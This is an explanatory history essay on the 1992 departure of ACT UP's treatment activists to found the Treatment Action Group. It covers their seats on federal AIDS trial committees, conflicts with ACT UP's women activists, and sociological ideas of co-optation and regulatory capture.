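# The Treatment Action Group's 1992 Break from ACT UP and the Charge of Co-optation

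## What was ACT UP, and how did some of its members win seats on government research committees?

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, was a protest group founded in New York in March 1987 to demand faster action against AIDS. Its members blocked streets and occupied offices, and some taught themselves enough science to argue with the researchers who ran the country's drug trials. In January 1992 the core of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee left to found the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Critics who stayed in ACT UP accused them of co-optation, meaning that officials and drug companies had absorbed them and weakened their demands. By the time of the split, some of those who left had sat for more than a year on the committees that planned federal AIDS research.

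### AIDS treatment around 1990

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that wears down the immune system over years. Most patients in this period died of opportunistic infections, illnesses that a healthy body fights off. Nearly 30,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1989, and the National Academy of Sciences expected more than 50,000 deaths a year by 1991, according to the introduction to activist David Barr's memoir, *Storming Montréal’s Palais de Congrès* (2002).

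AZT was the only approved drug that attacked the virus itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug, approved it in March 1987. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, charged about $10,000 a year for it. ACT UP held its first demonstration, on Wall Street, within days of the approval.

Anthony Fauci (1990), director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), told colleagues that a company trial had shown AZT lengthened survival in people with AIDS. He added that later federal trials had found it delayed symptoms in infected people who still felt well. But according to ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), half of people with AIDS could not tolerate the drug. Resistance was also a problem. Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20 Part II* recounts that doctors had known since the tuberculosis trials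 of the 1950s that a fast-adapting germ needs two or more drugs at once, but patients in 1990 had only one. In 1993 the Concorde trial cast doubt on early treatment too, as Mark Harrington recalled in his 1998 speech *Talk About a Revolution*.

### The Monday meeting

ACT UP grew out of a speech by the playwright Larry Kramer at a gay community center in Manhattan. About 300 people met two days later to form the group, which then met every Monday night. In *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization*, Sarah Schulman, a member who later wrote the group's history, told Jeff Ordower that between 300 and 700 people attended these meetings. They followed Robert's Rules of Order, a standard manual for running meetings, and made decisions by majority vote rather than consensus. Any project could go ahead if it fit the group's stated purpose of "direct action to end the AIDS crisis." Members who disliked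 a plan could argue against it, and if they lost, they didn't take part. Needle exchange for drug users went ahead in this way, despite some members' objections.

Members called the Monday meeting "the floor." Below it were committees that anyone could join, and each sent a representative to a Coordinating Committee, which worked out how to carry out the floor's decisions. Affinity groups, which were outside this structure, were groups of ten to fifteen people who met in private homes and planned their own protests, often illegal ones, without asking the floor. Members suspected that the police had infiltrated the Monday meeting, and government files that Schulman later reproduced supported their suspicion. ACT UP's volunteer lawyers defended the affinity groups even though they acted without the floor's approval.

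All this suited street protest well. It was less clear how it would work for a committee whose members would soon be talking privately with federal officials, since a deal with officials affects everyone in a way that a sit-in by fifteen friends does not.

### The Treatment and Data Committee

That committee began with Iris Long, a chemist from Queens. Long had studied nucleosides, the class of compounds that includes AZT, for a doctorate in pharmacy at the University of Connecticut, according to Fight Back's *Iris Long*. She was straight, married and older than most of the members, and had known no gay people before she came to ACT UP.

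In the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Jim Eigo* (2004), Eigo, an experimental playwright with no scientific training, remembered Long taking the microphone in November 1987 to propose a study group on how drugs get approved. The pitch was somewhat jumbled. Vito Russo, a historian of gay themes in film, then jumped up and told the audience that they had not listened properly, because this work could help the most people soonest. Two or three others joined Long and Eigo at the first session.

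Eigo dated the name "Treatment and Data" to February 1988, while Harrington placed the committee's formation after a demonstration that October. Both may be right, since Long's circle began as a study group under the Issues Committee, then became a subcommittee and later a separate committee. The data came largely from David Kirschenbaum, who obtained boxes of government documents through freedom-of-information requests, using the name of the lawyer David Barr. Peter Staley, who had HIV and had come to ACT UP from Wall Street, told the patient group #MEAction that members taught themselves, starting with introductory immunology textbooks and setting one another assignments. He admitted that some of their early proposals came more from anger than from knowledge.

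Long soon moved on to compiling a registry of New York trials. The committee had no formal leader, but Harrington, who wrote and edited many of its reports, became its leading voice on research policy, alongside Eigo, Barr and Staley. At its height the committee drew sixty people a week, many of whom never attended ACT UP's Monday meetings. This worried Eigo, so he wrote the general membership a weekly report on the committee's work.

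### Who controlled what

The committee's first target was the FDA. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded its headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Eigo and three colleagues had already written to federal researchers to propose that patients who had no treatment options left and could not join a trial should get the experimental drug while the trial went on. The proposal became known as parallel track, and Fauci endorsed it in June 1989. Under the first such program, more than 25,000 people received ddI, a drug related to AZT, before the FDA approved the drug in 1991.

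But the FDA could rule only on drugs that somebody had tested. Much of that testing depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and above all on NIAID, the NIH institute that Fauci ran. NIAID funded the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), which in May 1990 consisted of a statistical center and 47 units at universities and medical centers. Researchers at those units proposed studies, and the ACTG's committees chose among them. Its Executive Committee made the final funding decisions behind closed doors. Activists who wanted different drugs tested therefore had to influence those committees. Harrington described the move from the FDA to the ACTG as working back up the pipeline.

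In its 1989 agenda, ACT UP complained that three-quarters of the people in ACTG trials were in trials of AZT, while patients were dying of infections that received little attention. It demanded full voting members on every decision-making body in the federal AIDS program, listing the ACTG's Executive Committee first.

NIAID disputed much of this. ACT UP alleged that only 17 percent of trial participants had been in studies of opportunistic infections and cancers. Fauci replied, in the enclosures to his letter of May 16, 1990, that the share in infection studies had risen from 10 to 22 percent since July 1989, with a further 5.3 percent in cancer studies. Even by these figures, more than seven in ten participants were in neither kind of trial, which was roughly ACT UP's complaint.

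### From a gatecrashed meeting to a seat

Fauci was open to the activists before most of his researchers were. He attended an ACT UP meeting in October 1989, and members of the committee then began meeting him for dinner at his deputy's townhouse on Capitol Hill, according to The Nation Thailand's *Three decades before coronavirus, Anthony Fauci took heat from AIDS protesters* (2020), reprinted from The Washington Post. The journalist Bruce Nussbaum writes that Fauci also asked Daniel Hoth, who headed the ACTG program, to get the investigators used to having activists in the room. The investigators balked, and one asked how anyone could hold a serious scientific discussion next to a layman convinced that some unproven drug was a wonder.

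In November 1989, members of the Treatment and Data Committee turned up uninvited at an ACTG meeting. Harrington (1993) remarked drily in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research* that they were not warmly welcomed. The compromise that followed was a Community Constituency Group, made up of representatives from the populations AIDS had hit hardest, which would advise the ACTG at its quarterly meetings. NIAID's *ACTG Highlights* (1990) describes what looks like its forerunner, a 22-person "Patient Constituency Working Group" that the ACTG set up in January 1990 to recommend how patients should take part. The group's proposal was due before the Executive Committee in May.

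The activists turned down the advisory role as a token gesture. An adviser who met the researchers four times a year would hear about decisions after the committees had made them. The activists wanted open committee meetings and the right to vote in them.

On May 21, 1990, five days after Fauci's letter, about 1,000 people from around the country marched onto the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Staley's affinity group ran through the crowd with canisters of rainbow-colored smoke. Others lay down as if dead, planted cardboard tombstones or occupied Hoth's office. One chant went, "Ten years, one billion dollars, one drug, big deal." Police arrested 82 people. Fauci called the march interesting theater that was "not helpful," and an editorial in the next day's Washington Post accused the group of harassing scientists.

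A month later, at the International AIDS Conference in San Francisco, Fauci told Harrington that the ACTG would let them in. The ACTG opened its meetings and gave each of the 22 members of the Community Constituency Group a regular seat on one of its committees, including the Executive Committee. Harrington recalled more than 30 members in his 1998 speech, so the group may have grown. He wrote in 1993 that the activists had voting representation on every committee. The government covered the cost of taking part, which community groups could not have afforded. Harrington served on the committees on opportunistic infections and on primary infection until 1993, according to the Treatment Action Group.

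Fauci explained the decision at the San Francisco conference by saying that some activists were better informed about trials than many scientists could imagine, and that researchers "do not have a lock on correctness." He later added that officials needed a feel for "what would play in Peoria," meaning what people outside their own circle would accept. In their history of AIDS drug development, Peter Arno and Karyn Feiden write that Fauci wanted milder rhetoric in exchange for the seats. He told activists that those entering the system might have to change some of their methods, "but that doesn't mean they have to become Uncle Toms," a byword for servility.

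The march's own effect is hard to judge. Staley told #MEAction that demonstrations got activists into meetings, because officials hoped to prevent the next protest, and that the activists' knowledge kept them there. In Andrea Anderson's *Demonstrating Discontent, May 21, 1990* (2017), he made the smaller claim that the march showed the people who eventually changed their minds how much the goal mattered. Barr gave Fauci much of the credit, recalling that Fauci himself proposed the Community Constituency Group.

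The dates are consistent with both versions. Before the march on the NIH, Fauci already favored letting activists in, and the working group's proposal was on its way to the Executive Committee. But the investigators had resisted for months despite his support, and activists got full seats only after the march. Fauci feared at the time that the spectacle would turn the scientists further against ACT UP. Whether or not it did, he overruled them a few weeks later.

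### Insiders who were also outsiders

Here, insiders work with an institution to change it, while outsiders put public pressure on it. In 1990 the leading treatment activists did both, sometimes in the same week.

The clearest case is a dinner in March 1990, two months before the march, when Staley told Fauci that ACT UP was going to hold a gigantic demonstration in front of his building. Fauci tried to talk the activists out of it. Staley also promised to get himself arrested. Harrington later explained the warning as a courtesy, meant to let Fauci know that they could still discuss and debate afterwards. At the demonstration, Staley climbed onto the overhang above the entrance to Fauci's building, and the police pulled him down and handcuffed him. An officer was leading Staley through the ground floor when they met Fauci, who had hurried downstairs to check that Staley was unhurt. Staley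 told him, "I'm just doing my job," according to The Nation Thailand's reprint.

The San Francisco conference followed the same pattern. Staley addressed it from the podium, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported an unusual harmony between activists and scientists. Then, at the closing ceremony, ACT UP members carried out an idea of Barr's and drowned out the Secretary of Health and Human Services, Louis Sullivan, with whistles and foghorns. The committee seats did not make the activists quieter that week, if Fauci had expected them to.

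Not everyone in ACT UP knew that the group had an inside/outside strategy. Schulman told Ordower that nobody ever announced one at a Monday night meeting. She learned only later that the 1988 FDA demonstration was partly meant to get officials to take Barr's telephone calls, which they did the next day. Schulman thought the strategy was for the best, but that things might have ended differently if the rest of the members had known about it.

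Combining the roles grew harder as the subject became more technical. The public could easily picture the FDA as the agency that kept drugs from dying people, but criticizing how the ACTG ranked its trials took expertise that most people in the Monday meeting did not have. The Community Constituency Group also brought in people with other priorities. NIAID wanted racial minorities, women, injection drug users, people with hemophilia and children represented alongside gay men, and the new members soon disagreed with the established treatment activists over what the seats were for.

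## Why did the treatment activists leave ACT UP?

The activists who left ACT UP in January 1992 said infighting was getting in the way of research work that might save lives, in many cases their own. The infighting had grown out of a narrower complaint about access to federal officials, whom some members saw regularly while others had to fight for a single appointment.

### Who could get a meeting

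By mid-1990 the leaders of the Treatment and Data Committee, most of them men, routinely met NIAID officials. Fauci recalled that he "was becoming friends with some of them," and named Staley and Harrington, according to The Nation Thailand's reprint. The Women's Caucus had worked on treatment since 1988, at some distance from the committee, and had no such access. *Impure Science* (Epstein 1996), a sociologist's history of AIDS research, quotes Maxine Wolfe, a leading member who had been active in 1960s feminism, on what it took to get one meeting. The women staged a sit-in at the office of Daniel Hoth, the ACTG's head, phoned constantly and sent letters threatening another sit-in. They also "zapped" Hoth, confronting him in front of 5,000 colleagues at the San Francisco AIDS conference. Fauci met women activists about women's issues only once, for an hour, according to the London Review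 of Books review of Schulman's *Let the Record Show* (2021), a history of ACT UP.

Rebecca Pringle Smith, one of the women, remembered an explanation that went around at the time: "Fauci liked the men better because they were nice, and the women weren't." Gay City News repeated the remark in its review of Schulman's book. It can't be the whole explanation, because Staley's arrest at Fauci's building had not spoiled relations between the two men. The committee's grasp of trial design probably counted for more, since Fauci wanted advice he could use. The women were also asking for something he was less ready to give. He told activists that the exclusion of women from drug trials was not going to change.

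That exclusion also helped keep women's illnesses out of the official definition of AIDS. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had based the definition largely on the infections of gay men. It omitted conditions that only women get, such as pelvic inflammatory disease, so women who were sick with them could not claim the benefits that came with an AIDS diagnosis. The CDC replied that it had no data linking those conditions to HIV. But researchers kept most women who might become pregnant out of trials and did no pelvic examinations on the women they admitted, so the trials could not produce that data. Gena Corea, who wrote a book on women and AIDS, called this a "crazy-making politics of knowledge," as Epstein recounts. After a four-year campaign, ACT UP got the CDC to change the definition.

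The ban on women of childbearing age dated back to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects around 1960 and cost its makers very large sums in compensation. The London Review of Books suggests that a signed waiver could have dealt with the problem for women who wanted to join. New York activists calculated in 1991 that women made up 6.7 percent of ACTG participants but 9.8 percent of official AIDS cases. Women therefore had about two-thirds as many trial places as their share of official cases would have given them. The activists thought the true gap was wider because the official count missed so many women.

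### The vote on the San Francisco plenary

At the San Francisco conference in June 1990, women from ACT UP wanted to disrupt a plenary session. Barr and Harrington urged the membership to prevent the disruption, and ACT UP voted to do so, according to the Gay City News review. The two men said they wanted to maintain dialogue with researchers. The women answered that the research being presented was "not valid science" because it left out women.

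ACT UP continued to use disruption that week, and the idea of drowning out the health secretary at the closing ceremony was Barr's. Barr and Harrington could have defended treating the secretary differently from the scientists at the plenary, because the secretary was a politician who designed no trials, whereas the committee had to work with the scientists for years. But this meant that the members who already had relationships with researchers were deciding which protests those relationships could withstand.

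The vote also broke with ACT UP's custom of leaving members free to protest on their own, since a majority told a minority not to protest. Some months later, women in ACT UP tried to restrain the treatment activists by the same means, and the treatment activists found it intolerable.

### Newcomers on the Community Constituency Group

The Community Constituency Group brought the disagreement into the government's meetings. According to Epstein, the group was the first place where activists from all the communities it represented talked about AIDS treatment together. He leaves open whether officials wanted to dilute the influence of gay men or simply thought broad representation was good politics.

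The newcomers had reason to arrive with long agendas. In 1989, Los Angeles Times reporter Robert Steinbrook had used government documents to show how the ACTG's trial population differed from the people who had AIDS.

| Group | Share of adult US AIDS patients | Share of ACTG trial participants |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino people | 42% | 20% |
| Injection drug users | 28% | 11% |

Five of the thirteen cities with the most AIDS cases, including Houston and Philadelphia, had no ACTG unit. When the ACT UP member Richard Elovich asked Fauci why trials shut out drug users, Fauci called them "a noncompliant population" who would not keep to a trial's regimen. Elovich was enraged and told Fauci that he was a recovered addict himself. Some doctors also disagreed with Fauci, saying that drug users in treatment programs made good research subjects.

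Activists of color had long awaited this chance to raise such matters with officials, along with others that had little to do with trials. The established treatment activists thought the group should keep to the business of the ACTG and urged the newcomers to "get up to speed." At a conference of treatment activists just before one of the group's meetings, critics called the Treatment and Data agenda a "white male" approach to health care. They said it was all about developing drugs and ignored how people would pay for them. About a third of ACT UP's members had no health insurance, according to the Gay City News review.

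The charge that the treatment activists were indifferent to the poor was harder to prove. Eigo told Schulman in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Jim Eigo Interview* (2004) that after parallel track he wanted to move from drug approval to reforming Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security, with the goal of universal health care. He formed a study group that met at the offices of a gay legal organization. Its members included Staley, a former Wall Street man whom critics might least have expected to join. The group made no progress, which Eigo blamed on the quarrels in ACT UP and the size of the subject. A campaign against one FDA rule could succeed within months, but he could not see how to find a similarly narrow target in health insurance.

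Barr called the Community Constituency Group "a great experiment," but said that its members' knowledge varied widely. The group included people with AIDS who had never seen a clinical trial, as well as Harrington and Martin Delaney, the head of the San Francisco treatment group Project Inform. Barr described the difficulty fairly, but the treatment activists were partly responsible for it because they had found no good way to pass on what they knew. One member who later stayed in ACT UP described a Treatment and Data meeting in about 1990 at which the core members talked to one another in acronyms and complained of overwork, while another 20 or 30 people sat mostly silent at the back, "waiting for a revelation."

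When Jason Heyman, a San Francisco activist, tried to raise alternative treatments at a meeting of the constituency group, a prominent East Coast treatment activist told him to leave the room. This galled Heyman because he was being rude and making demands, exactly as the activists on the inside had done to get there. He did not object to their being on the inside.

### The trial of AZT in pregnancy

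The worst scene was over a trial that did enroll women. A pregnant woman with HIV can pass the virus to her child, and since 1988 the ACTG had been planning a trial, ACTG 076, to test whether AZT would prevent this. According to NIAID's *Clinical Alert* (1994), women entered the trial between the 14th and 34th weeks of pregnancy. Researchers randomly assigned them to AZT or a placebo, and neither the women nor their doctors knew which. A woman in the AZT group took the drug five times a day until labor and received it through a drip during delivery. Her baby then took it as a syrup for six weeks.

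To enter the trial, a woman needed more than 200 CD4 cells per cubic millimeter of blood. HIV destroys these immune cells, also called T cells, and a count below 200 usually meant advanced disease. She also had to have no medical need for AZT herself. The main outcome was whether the baby had HIV.

Members of the Women's Caucus, most of them white, attacked the plan at an ACTG committee meeting as "bad science" and "unethical." They objected, among other things, that it put fetuses ahead of adult women. In their view, medicine had long seen women with HIV chiefly as "vectors" or "vessels" who might infect a man or a baby. A separate NIAID study, on the safety of AZT in pregnancy, fits this criticism fairly well, because its participants were to stop taking AZT after delivery, although the staff would try to place them in other trials where they could get it.

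Outside experts also doubted the plan for ACTG 076, though not necessarily for the same reasons as the women. Pink Sheet's *AZT Perinatal HIV Indication Phase III Protocol*, a drug-industry news report, records that the FDA's advisory committee on antiviral drugs voted not to recommend that the trial go ahead as presented. The committee proposed changes and asked for a pilot study first.

Several Black women who helped to run the trial denounced the protesters at the meeting. Black and Latino members of the constituency group then called ACT UP racist, and the meeting ended in chaos. Their anger is understandable, because a mostly white group was attacking a study that Black women were helping to run and that might protect the children of Black and Latina mothers. Only 19 percent of the women who eventually enrolled were white and non-Hispanic. The caucus had come to speak for women with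 HIV, but other women at the meeting rejected its claim to do so.

In February 1994, an independent board monitoring the trial found the interim result so clear that it recommended offering AZT at once to all the women who had not yet given birth and to babies under six weeks old. By then 477 women had enrolled, and researchers had enough data on 364 babies.

| | AZT | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Babies in the analysis | 180 | 184 |
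| Babies with HIV | 13 | 40 |
| Estimated infection rate at 18 months | 8.3% | 25.5% |

The estimated rates are higher than the raw percentages because they account for babies whom doctors had not yet followed for the full 18 months. AZT cut the risk of infection by about two-thirds. Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics and Pave Way for Prevention* (1998) gives slightly lower rates, 7.6 and 22.6 percent, which also amount to a reduction of about two-thirds. On either set of figures, treating six or seven women prevented about one infection.

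The researchers got a clear answer to a clear question, which refutes the charge of bad science, at least against the trial as it was run. If protest had stopped the trial, doctors would have gone longer without a way to protect these babies.

The complaint about priorities is harder to dismiss, since the success of ACTG 076 for infants is no evidence that women were getting the research they needed. Researchers followed the mothers' disease for six months after the birth, whereas HIV typically took about ten years to develop into AIDS. They found no significant difference in CD4 counts between the AZT and placebo groups, which was reassuring about short-term harm but did not show that the mothers had benefited. The researchers had not designed the trial to find such a benefit. They had picked women who did not yet need treatment and whose median CD4 count was a fairly healthy 550. A woman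 who was already sick would have learned very little from the trial about how to stay alive.

### The hotel lobby

After the sit-in and the zap, Hoth and Fauci agreed to hold a National Conference on Women and HIV Infection in December 1990. The conference was tense and acrimonious. As it closed, three of the women activists ran into members of the Treatment and Data Committee in the lobby of the Sheraton hotel. The committee members were going to a social event that the women had known nothing about. Risa Dennenberg, one of the three, wrote in the gay magazine OutWeek that the event was "with these same dreaded government bureaucrats," in a passage that Epstein quotes.

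The committee considered an evening with officials ordinary business. But the women had spent months forcing these officials to hold a conference on women, and the conference had been bitter. Now they found that members of their own organization were socializing with the same officials. Nobody from the Women's Caucus would be there to hear what was said, and the secrecy made it worse. ACT UP had never openly discussed dividing its work between insiders and outsiders, so it had no agreed rule about who could meet officials or what obligations they then had to other members.

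### The moratorium

Soon women in ACT UP, whom Epstein identifies as members of its Women's Action Committee, proposed that the organization stop all face-to-face meetings with government officials for six months. The idea probably came from the previous year's experience. As long as officials could meet with the ACT UP members they liked, they could say they were listening to activists while ignoring the women. If nobody in ACT UP would meet with them, officials would have to deal with the organization as a whole.

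For the treatment activists, this challenged the purpose of two years' work. Harrington, still in disbelief several years later, said of the seat at the table, "There was a faction in ACT UP that didn't want us to claim it." He pointed out that ACT UP had been demanding that seat for years. The statement that opened ACT UP's meetings also supported his position. According to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, it included the line "we meet with government and public health officials."

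Eigo remembered huge ill will inside the committee over the proposal. Many of its core members had HIV and believed that patients had a right to help make decisions about the drugs they would depend on. They felt that people who mostly did not have the disease wanted to "handcuff them" when they were facing death. Six months was a long time to them. Harrington (2002) later wrote in *A Peek Back at TAG's First Year* that the approved antiviral drugs extended life by only a year or two.

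The proposal ACT UP voted on may have been much milder. In *Let the Record Show*, Schulman writes that most of the people she interviewed about the split, including Harrington, misremembered it. By the time it reached the floor, it would have halted only meetings about women that the group had not approved. Schulman argues that the rule would technically not have affected the committee's work, since the committee was not meeting officials about women. She reads it as an admission of defeat by members who had failed to get access and now wanted some control over their own subject.

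Her correction matters because the sweeping version makes the women look far more destructive. But even the narrow rule would have been awkward to apply. The ACTG's committees dealt with trials for everyone, including ACTG 076, so it would have been unclear whether a treatment activist with a seat on such a committee needed ACT UP's approval before discussing that trial. The committee members may also have objected to the principle as much as to the scope. If the floor could decide who could speak to officials about women, it could later do the same for any other subject.

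The outcome of the vote is uncertain, but the treatment activists probably won. Eigo spoke of committee members "being told by the floor" to stay away from Fauci for six months, which sounds as if the broad version passed. In the same interview, though, he said his side won its fights on the floor "virtually all the time." Harrington kept his ACTG committee work until 1993, so a general ban either failed or had little effect.

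The treatment activists were still winning votes, but this did not help them much. Eigo said that they were by then winning by about 60 to 40, where they had once had near unanimity. That was not enough for him, because he was HIV-negative and thought he should not speak for people with AIDS on federal panels without a united movement behind him. Harrington and Staley, who had HIV, could claim to speak for themselves.

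### Two sides of the room

During this period the Monday meeting outgrew the gay community center and moved to a hall at Cooper Union, a Manhattan college. Ron Goldberg, who took turns chairing it, recalled in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Ron Goldberg* (2004) that the factions sat on opposite sides of the room. Harrington, Staley and Charlie Franchino led the Treatment and Data side. Wolfe represented the other side, which cared more about protest and building a movement. Goldberg's theory, which he admitted was only his own, was that each wanted what the other had. Wolfe badly wanted the respect that came with a seat at the table, and Harrington and Staley wanted to be leaders a crowd would follow.

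Goldberg also described a "time clock" problem that made debate very difficult. When one member asked where ACT UP should be in two years, another would answer that he wouldn't be here then, and nobody could argue with that. Long-term aims such as universal health care were bound to suffer, although many of the people who stood to gain from them were dying too.

The two sides did not divide by HIV status, however. When Eigo suggested that they partly had, Schulman told him that plenty of people with HIV had stayed in ACT UP and that some of those who left were negative. Goldberg thought HIV status contributed to the division without defining it. The sides did not divide neatly by sex either. Only seven of the 24 members of Wolfe's working group on the AIDS definition were women. Schulman suggests that the split lay "between people who were allowed inside, and people who were kept outside."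 This seems more accurate, since it explains why the two sides came to disagree so deeply about whether meeting officials did any good. The treatment activists had seen officials change their minds over dinner, while the women had made their gains through sit-ins.

In late 1991 activists learned that a new class of drugs they had been hoping for was failing in trials. The drugs, including Merck's "L drugs" and nevirapine, were designed to block an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce, but the virus mutated to resist them within days or weeks. Theo Smart of ACT UP called the news "nothing short of shattering." Staley told the San Francisco Examiner that he, the basketball player Magic Johnson and a million other infected Americans were going to die.

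Barr said the fights at ACT UP meetings took "all this time and energy" away from work that had been succeeding. The thought of leaving pained him, but he described ACT UP as "a participatory democracy with nine hundred people in the room" and said one could only do that for so long.

### The departure

The treatment activists had their own group, TAG, before they left. Eigo recalled that it formed inside ACT UP because its members wanted to do things without first taking them through ACT UP's general meeting. In September 1991, Staley and a small band calling themselves the Treatment Action Guerrillas pulled a giant inflatable condom over the Virginia home of Senator Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of federal AIDS programs. The stunt was in the tradition of ACT UP's affinity groups and showed that the activists were still willing to protest. They later kept the initials for the Treatment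 Action Group.

This earlier start probably explains why sources disagree about the date of the split. In *Marked Man*, a magazine profile of Harrington, Kurth (1998) dates it to 1991, but Harrington and Schulman date it to January 1992. Their date is better for the departure, and 1991 is about when the group began within ACT UP.

Few people left. Harrington wrote of "a dozen treatment activists," and in the interview *Sarah Schulman with Pac Pobric* (Pobric, 2021), Schulman said that "only 12 people left." Other accounts give about twenty, perhaps because they include people who joined TAG soon afterwards. Even twenty would have been only a third of the sixty who came to Treatment and Data each week at its height, and a tiny part of ACT UP. But those who left included the people who knew the most about the research system and had the closest dealings with the officials who ran it.

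Harrington said the dozen who left wanted to concentrate on research and treatment, and that infighting was getting in the way. He also noted that ACT UP was in crisis, with many of its leaders and members falling ill or dying. Wolfe thought that those who left were serving themselves and had separated medicine from politics. The new group would choose its own members and could act without first winning a vote on the floor of ACT UP.

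Goldberg, who got along with both camps, granted that the activists who left may well have been right that their way of getting drugs was faster. He thought ACT UP could still have found a way to use both kinds of work, because an outside force was still useful. By then, though, the group had taken on too many issues and lost too many people to death and exhaustion.

Eigo did not leave with his old colleagues. "I wanted to be a community activist," he told the ACT UP Oral History Project, and he did not want to become an AIDS professional. He would not condemn those who left, since he did not have the disease and they might be dealing with it every day. His last important paper for ACT UP proposed a committee to settle disputes between its factions before they tore the group apart. He was too exhausted to carry out the proposal, and left ACT UP after several more months.

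## What was TAG accused of, and was it an unaccountable elite?

TAG's critics made five separate accusations and usually combined several of them. They said that TAG was an elite, that it answered to nobody, that it served drug companies, that it served government scientists, and that it separated medicine from politics. One of these could be true and another false, since a small circle of well-connected men could still fight the drug companies hard.

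### The critics and their charges

Maxine Wolfe objected most to separating medicine from politics. Her side of ACT UP held that homophobia, housing discrimination and health insurers endangered people with HIV as much as the infections did, according to PopMatters' *AIDS Activism and Sarah Schulman's Joyous Anger*, a review of Schulman's book. Wolfe's side thought TAG cared only about the medical problems and that its members had grown far too friendly with Fauci.

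POZ's *Alive and Kicking*, a defense of ACT UP from about 1997, made Wolfe's complaint on scientific grounds. It argued that the movement's self-taught "experts" treated the number of women in drug trials as a "social" issue, a matter of fairness rather than something central to research. But hormones and liver function can affect how much of a drug a person needs, so a trial with few women cannot show what dose women should take. Only one AIDS trial had ever recruited enough women to compare the sexes. In that trial, women who lowered their own doses of ddI did as well as men who did not. Nobody knew whether the standard dose of protease inhibitors, then powerful new drugs, was also wrong for women.

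This is a good argument, and Fauci had already conceded part of it. Epstein quotes him as saying in 1994 that giving a drug to people on Park Avenue could show whether it acted against the virus, but that working out how best to use it in particular populations took a more varied group of patients.

The treatment activists did more to broaden access to trials than their critics allowed, though. A review of Schulman's book in Gay City News reports a view that they did not fight to widen the range of people in trials. But ACT UP's 1989 research agenda demanded access to trials for every social group the epidemic had hit. The activists and statisticians at the NIH also got investigators to relax rules that kept people out, such as bans on patients taking other medicines. Those changes probably helped sick gay men at least as much as anyone else, and women were still scarce in the trials in 1991.

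The charge of elitism was in print by early 1993. Kimberly Smith wrote in *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, an article in the socialist magazine Against the Current, that some "wealthy and influential" members had left to form an invitation-only group. Five years later George Carter, who was still in ACT UP, complained to Kurth that TAG had "no community presence" and worked in a "backroom-type way." He also objected that TAG's campaign to reform NIH research had not addressed conflicts of interest between scientists and drug companies or won a rule requiring tests of all drugs in women. He added that he had always had enormous respect for Harrington.

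Critics who accused activists of serving companies and officials often named no one. *Alive and Kicking* called activists with administration jobs or seats on federal committees "AIDScrats," and mocked the "AIDS thought leaders" whom drug companies invited to give their views. According to *Money Changes Everything*, activists also quarreled over a million dollars in research funding from Burroughs Wellcome, which some called "dirty money."

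Larry Kramer's criticism of TAG was nearly the opposite. His remark to Kurth that it was "right-wing" was more of an insult than a description, but he explained himself better in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Interview of Larry Kramer* (2004). When Wolfe and others objected to going inside, Kramer had asked whether they were crazy, since there was only so much anyone could do from the outside. He had worked in the film business, where, in his experience, a successful company had one executive who fired people and another who kept everybody happy, and the two compared notes at the end of the day. He wanted ACT UP's protesters and negotiators to work like that. Instead, he said, the negotiators became "drunk on hubris," just as Wolfe had predicted, and decided they no longer needed anyone fighting for them outside. Kramer was accusing them of abandoning their partners, but he did not suggest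 that they had switched sides.

### What co-optation and capture mean

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its standard definition in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in the South. An organization co-opts people when it takes them into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or survival. The Authority needed local allies, so it let the state agricultural colleges, and the farm lobby tied to them, run much of its farm program. These allies, who mainly represented better-off farmers, protected the agency politically and in return gained enough influence to turn it away from some of its own conservation plans.

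Selznick separated formal co-optation, in which an organization shares only the appearance of responsibility, from informal co-optation, in which it quietly shares power with people strong enough to harm it. The advisory group that NIAID offered the activists in 1989 looks like the formal kind, but the voting seats of 1990 gave them some real power. By Selznick's definition, Fauci co-opted the treatment activists as soon as he seated them. That alone is no criticism of them, because a co-opted group can also change the organization that takes it in. In Selznick's study, the farm lobby changed the Tennessee Valley Authority at least as much as it was changed.

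TAG's critics meant something closer to the definition used by another sociologist, William Gamson. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), Gamson studied 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. He recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice, and whether its supporters gained the benefits it sought.

| | Supporters gain new benefits | Supporters gain none |
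|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents do not accept it | Pre-emption | Collapse |

TAG's founders clearly won acceptance, so whether they were co-opted under Gamson's scheme depends on whether people with HIV benefited from that acceptance. The women who changed the definition of AIDS came close to pre-emption, since they won much of what they wanted while officials still kept them at a distance. Gamson's table works less well for a movement whose supporters want different things. If treatment activism helped gay men with insurance but did nothing for uninsured women, it would count as a full response for the men and co-optation for the women.

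The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), requiring proof that an industry deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest. In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak described a "cultural" capture that can happen without bribes, when regulators come to share the outlook of people they admire, identify with or often meet. TAG was not a regulator, but it claimed to keep watch on drug companies and the NIH, and its leading members had been having dinner with Fauci since about 1989.

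Four questions follow from these definitions:

1. Did TAG's demands weaken once it had access?
2. Did it act against the interests of the officials and companies that had let it in?
3. Did its money depend on them?
4. Could the people it spoke for correct it?

Weaker demands would suggest co-optation in Gamson's sense, although people also change their demands when they learn something. A group that regularly harms the institutions hosting it is hard to call captured, even if it takes their money, but needing the money gives it a reason to hold back. It also matters whether the people a group speaks for can correct it, because in the Tennessee Valley, tenants and Black farmers could not overrule the prosperous farmers who passed for the "grass roots."

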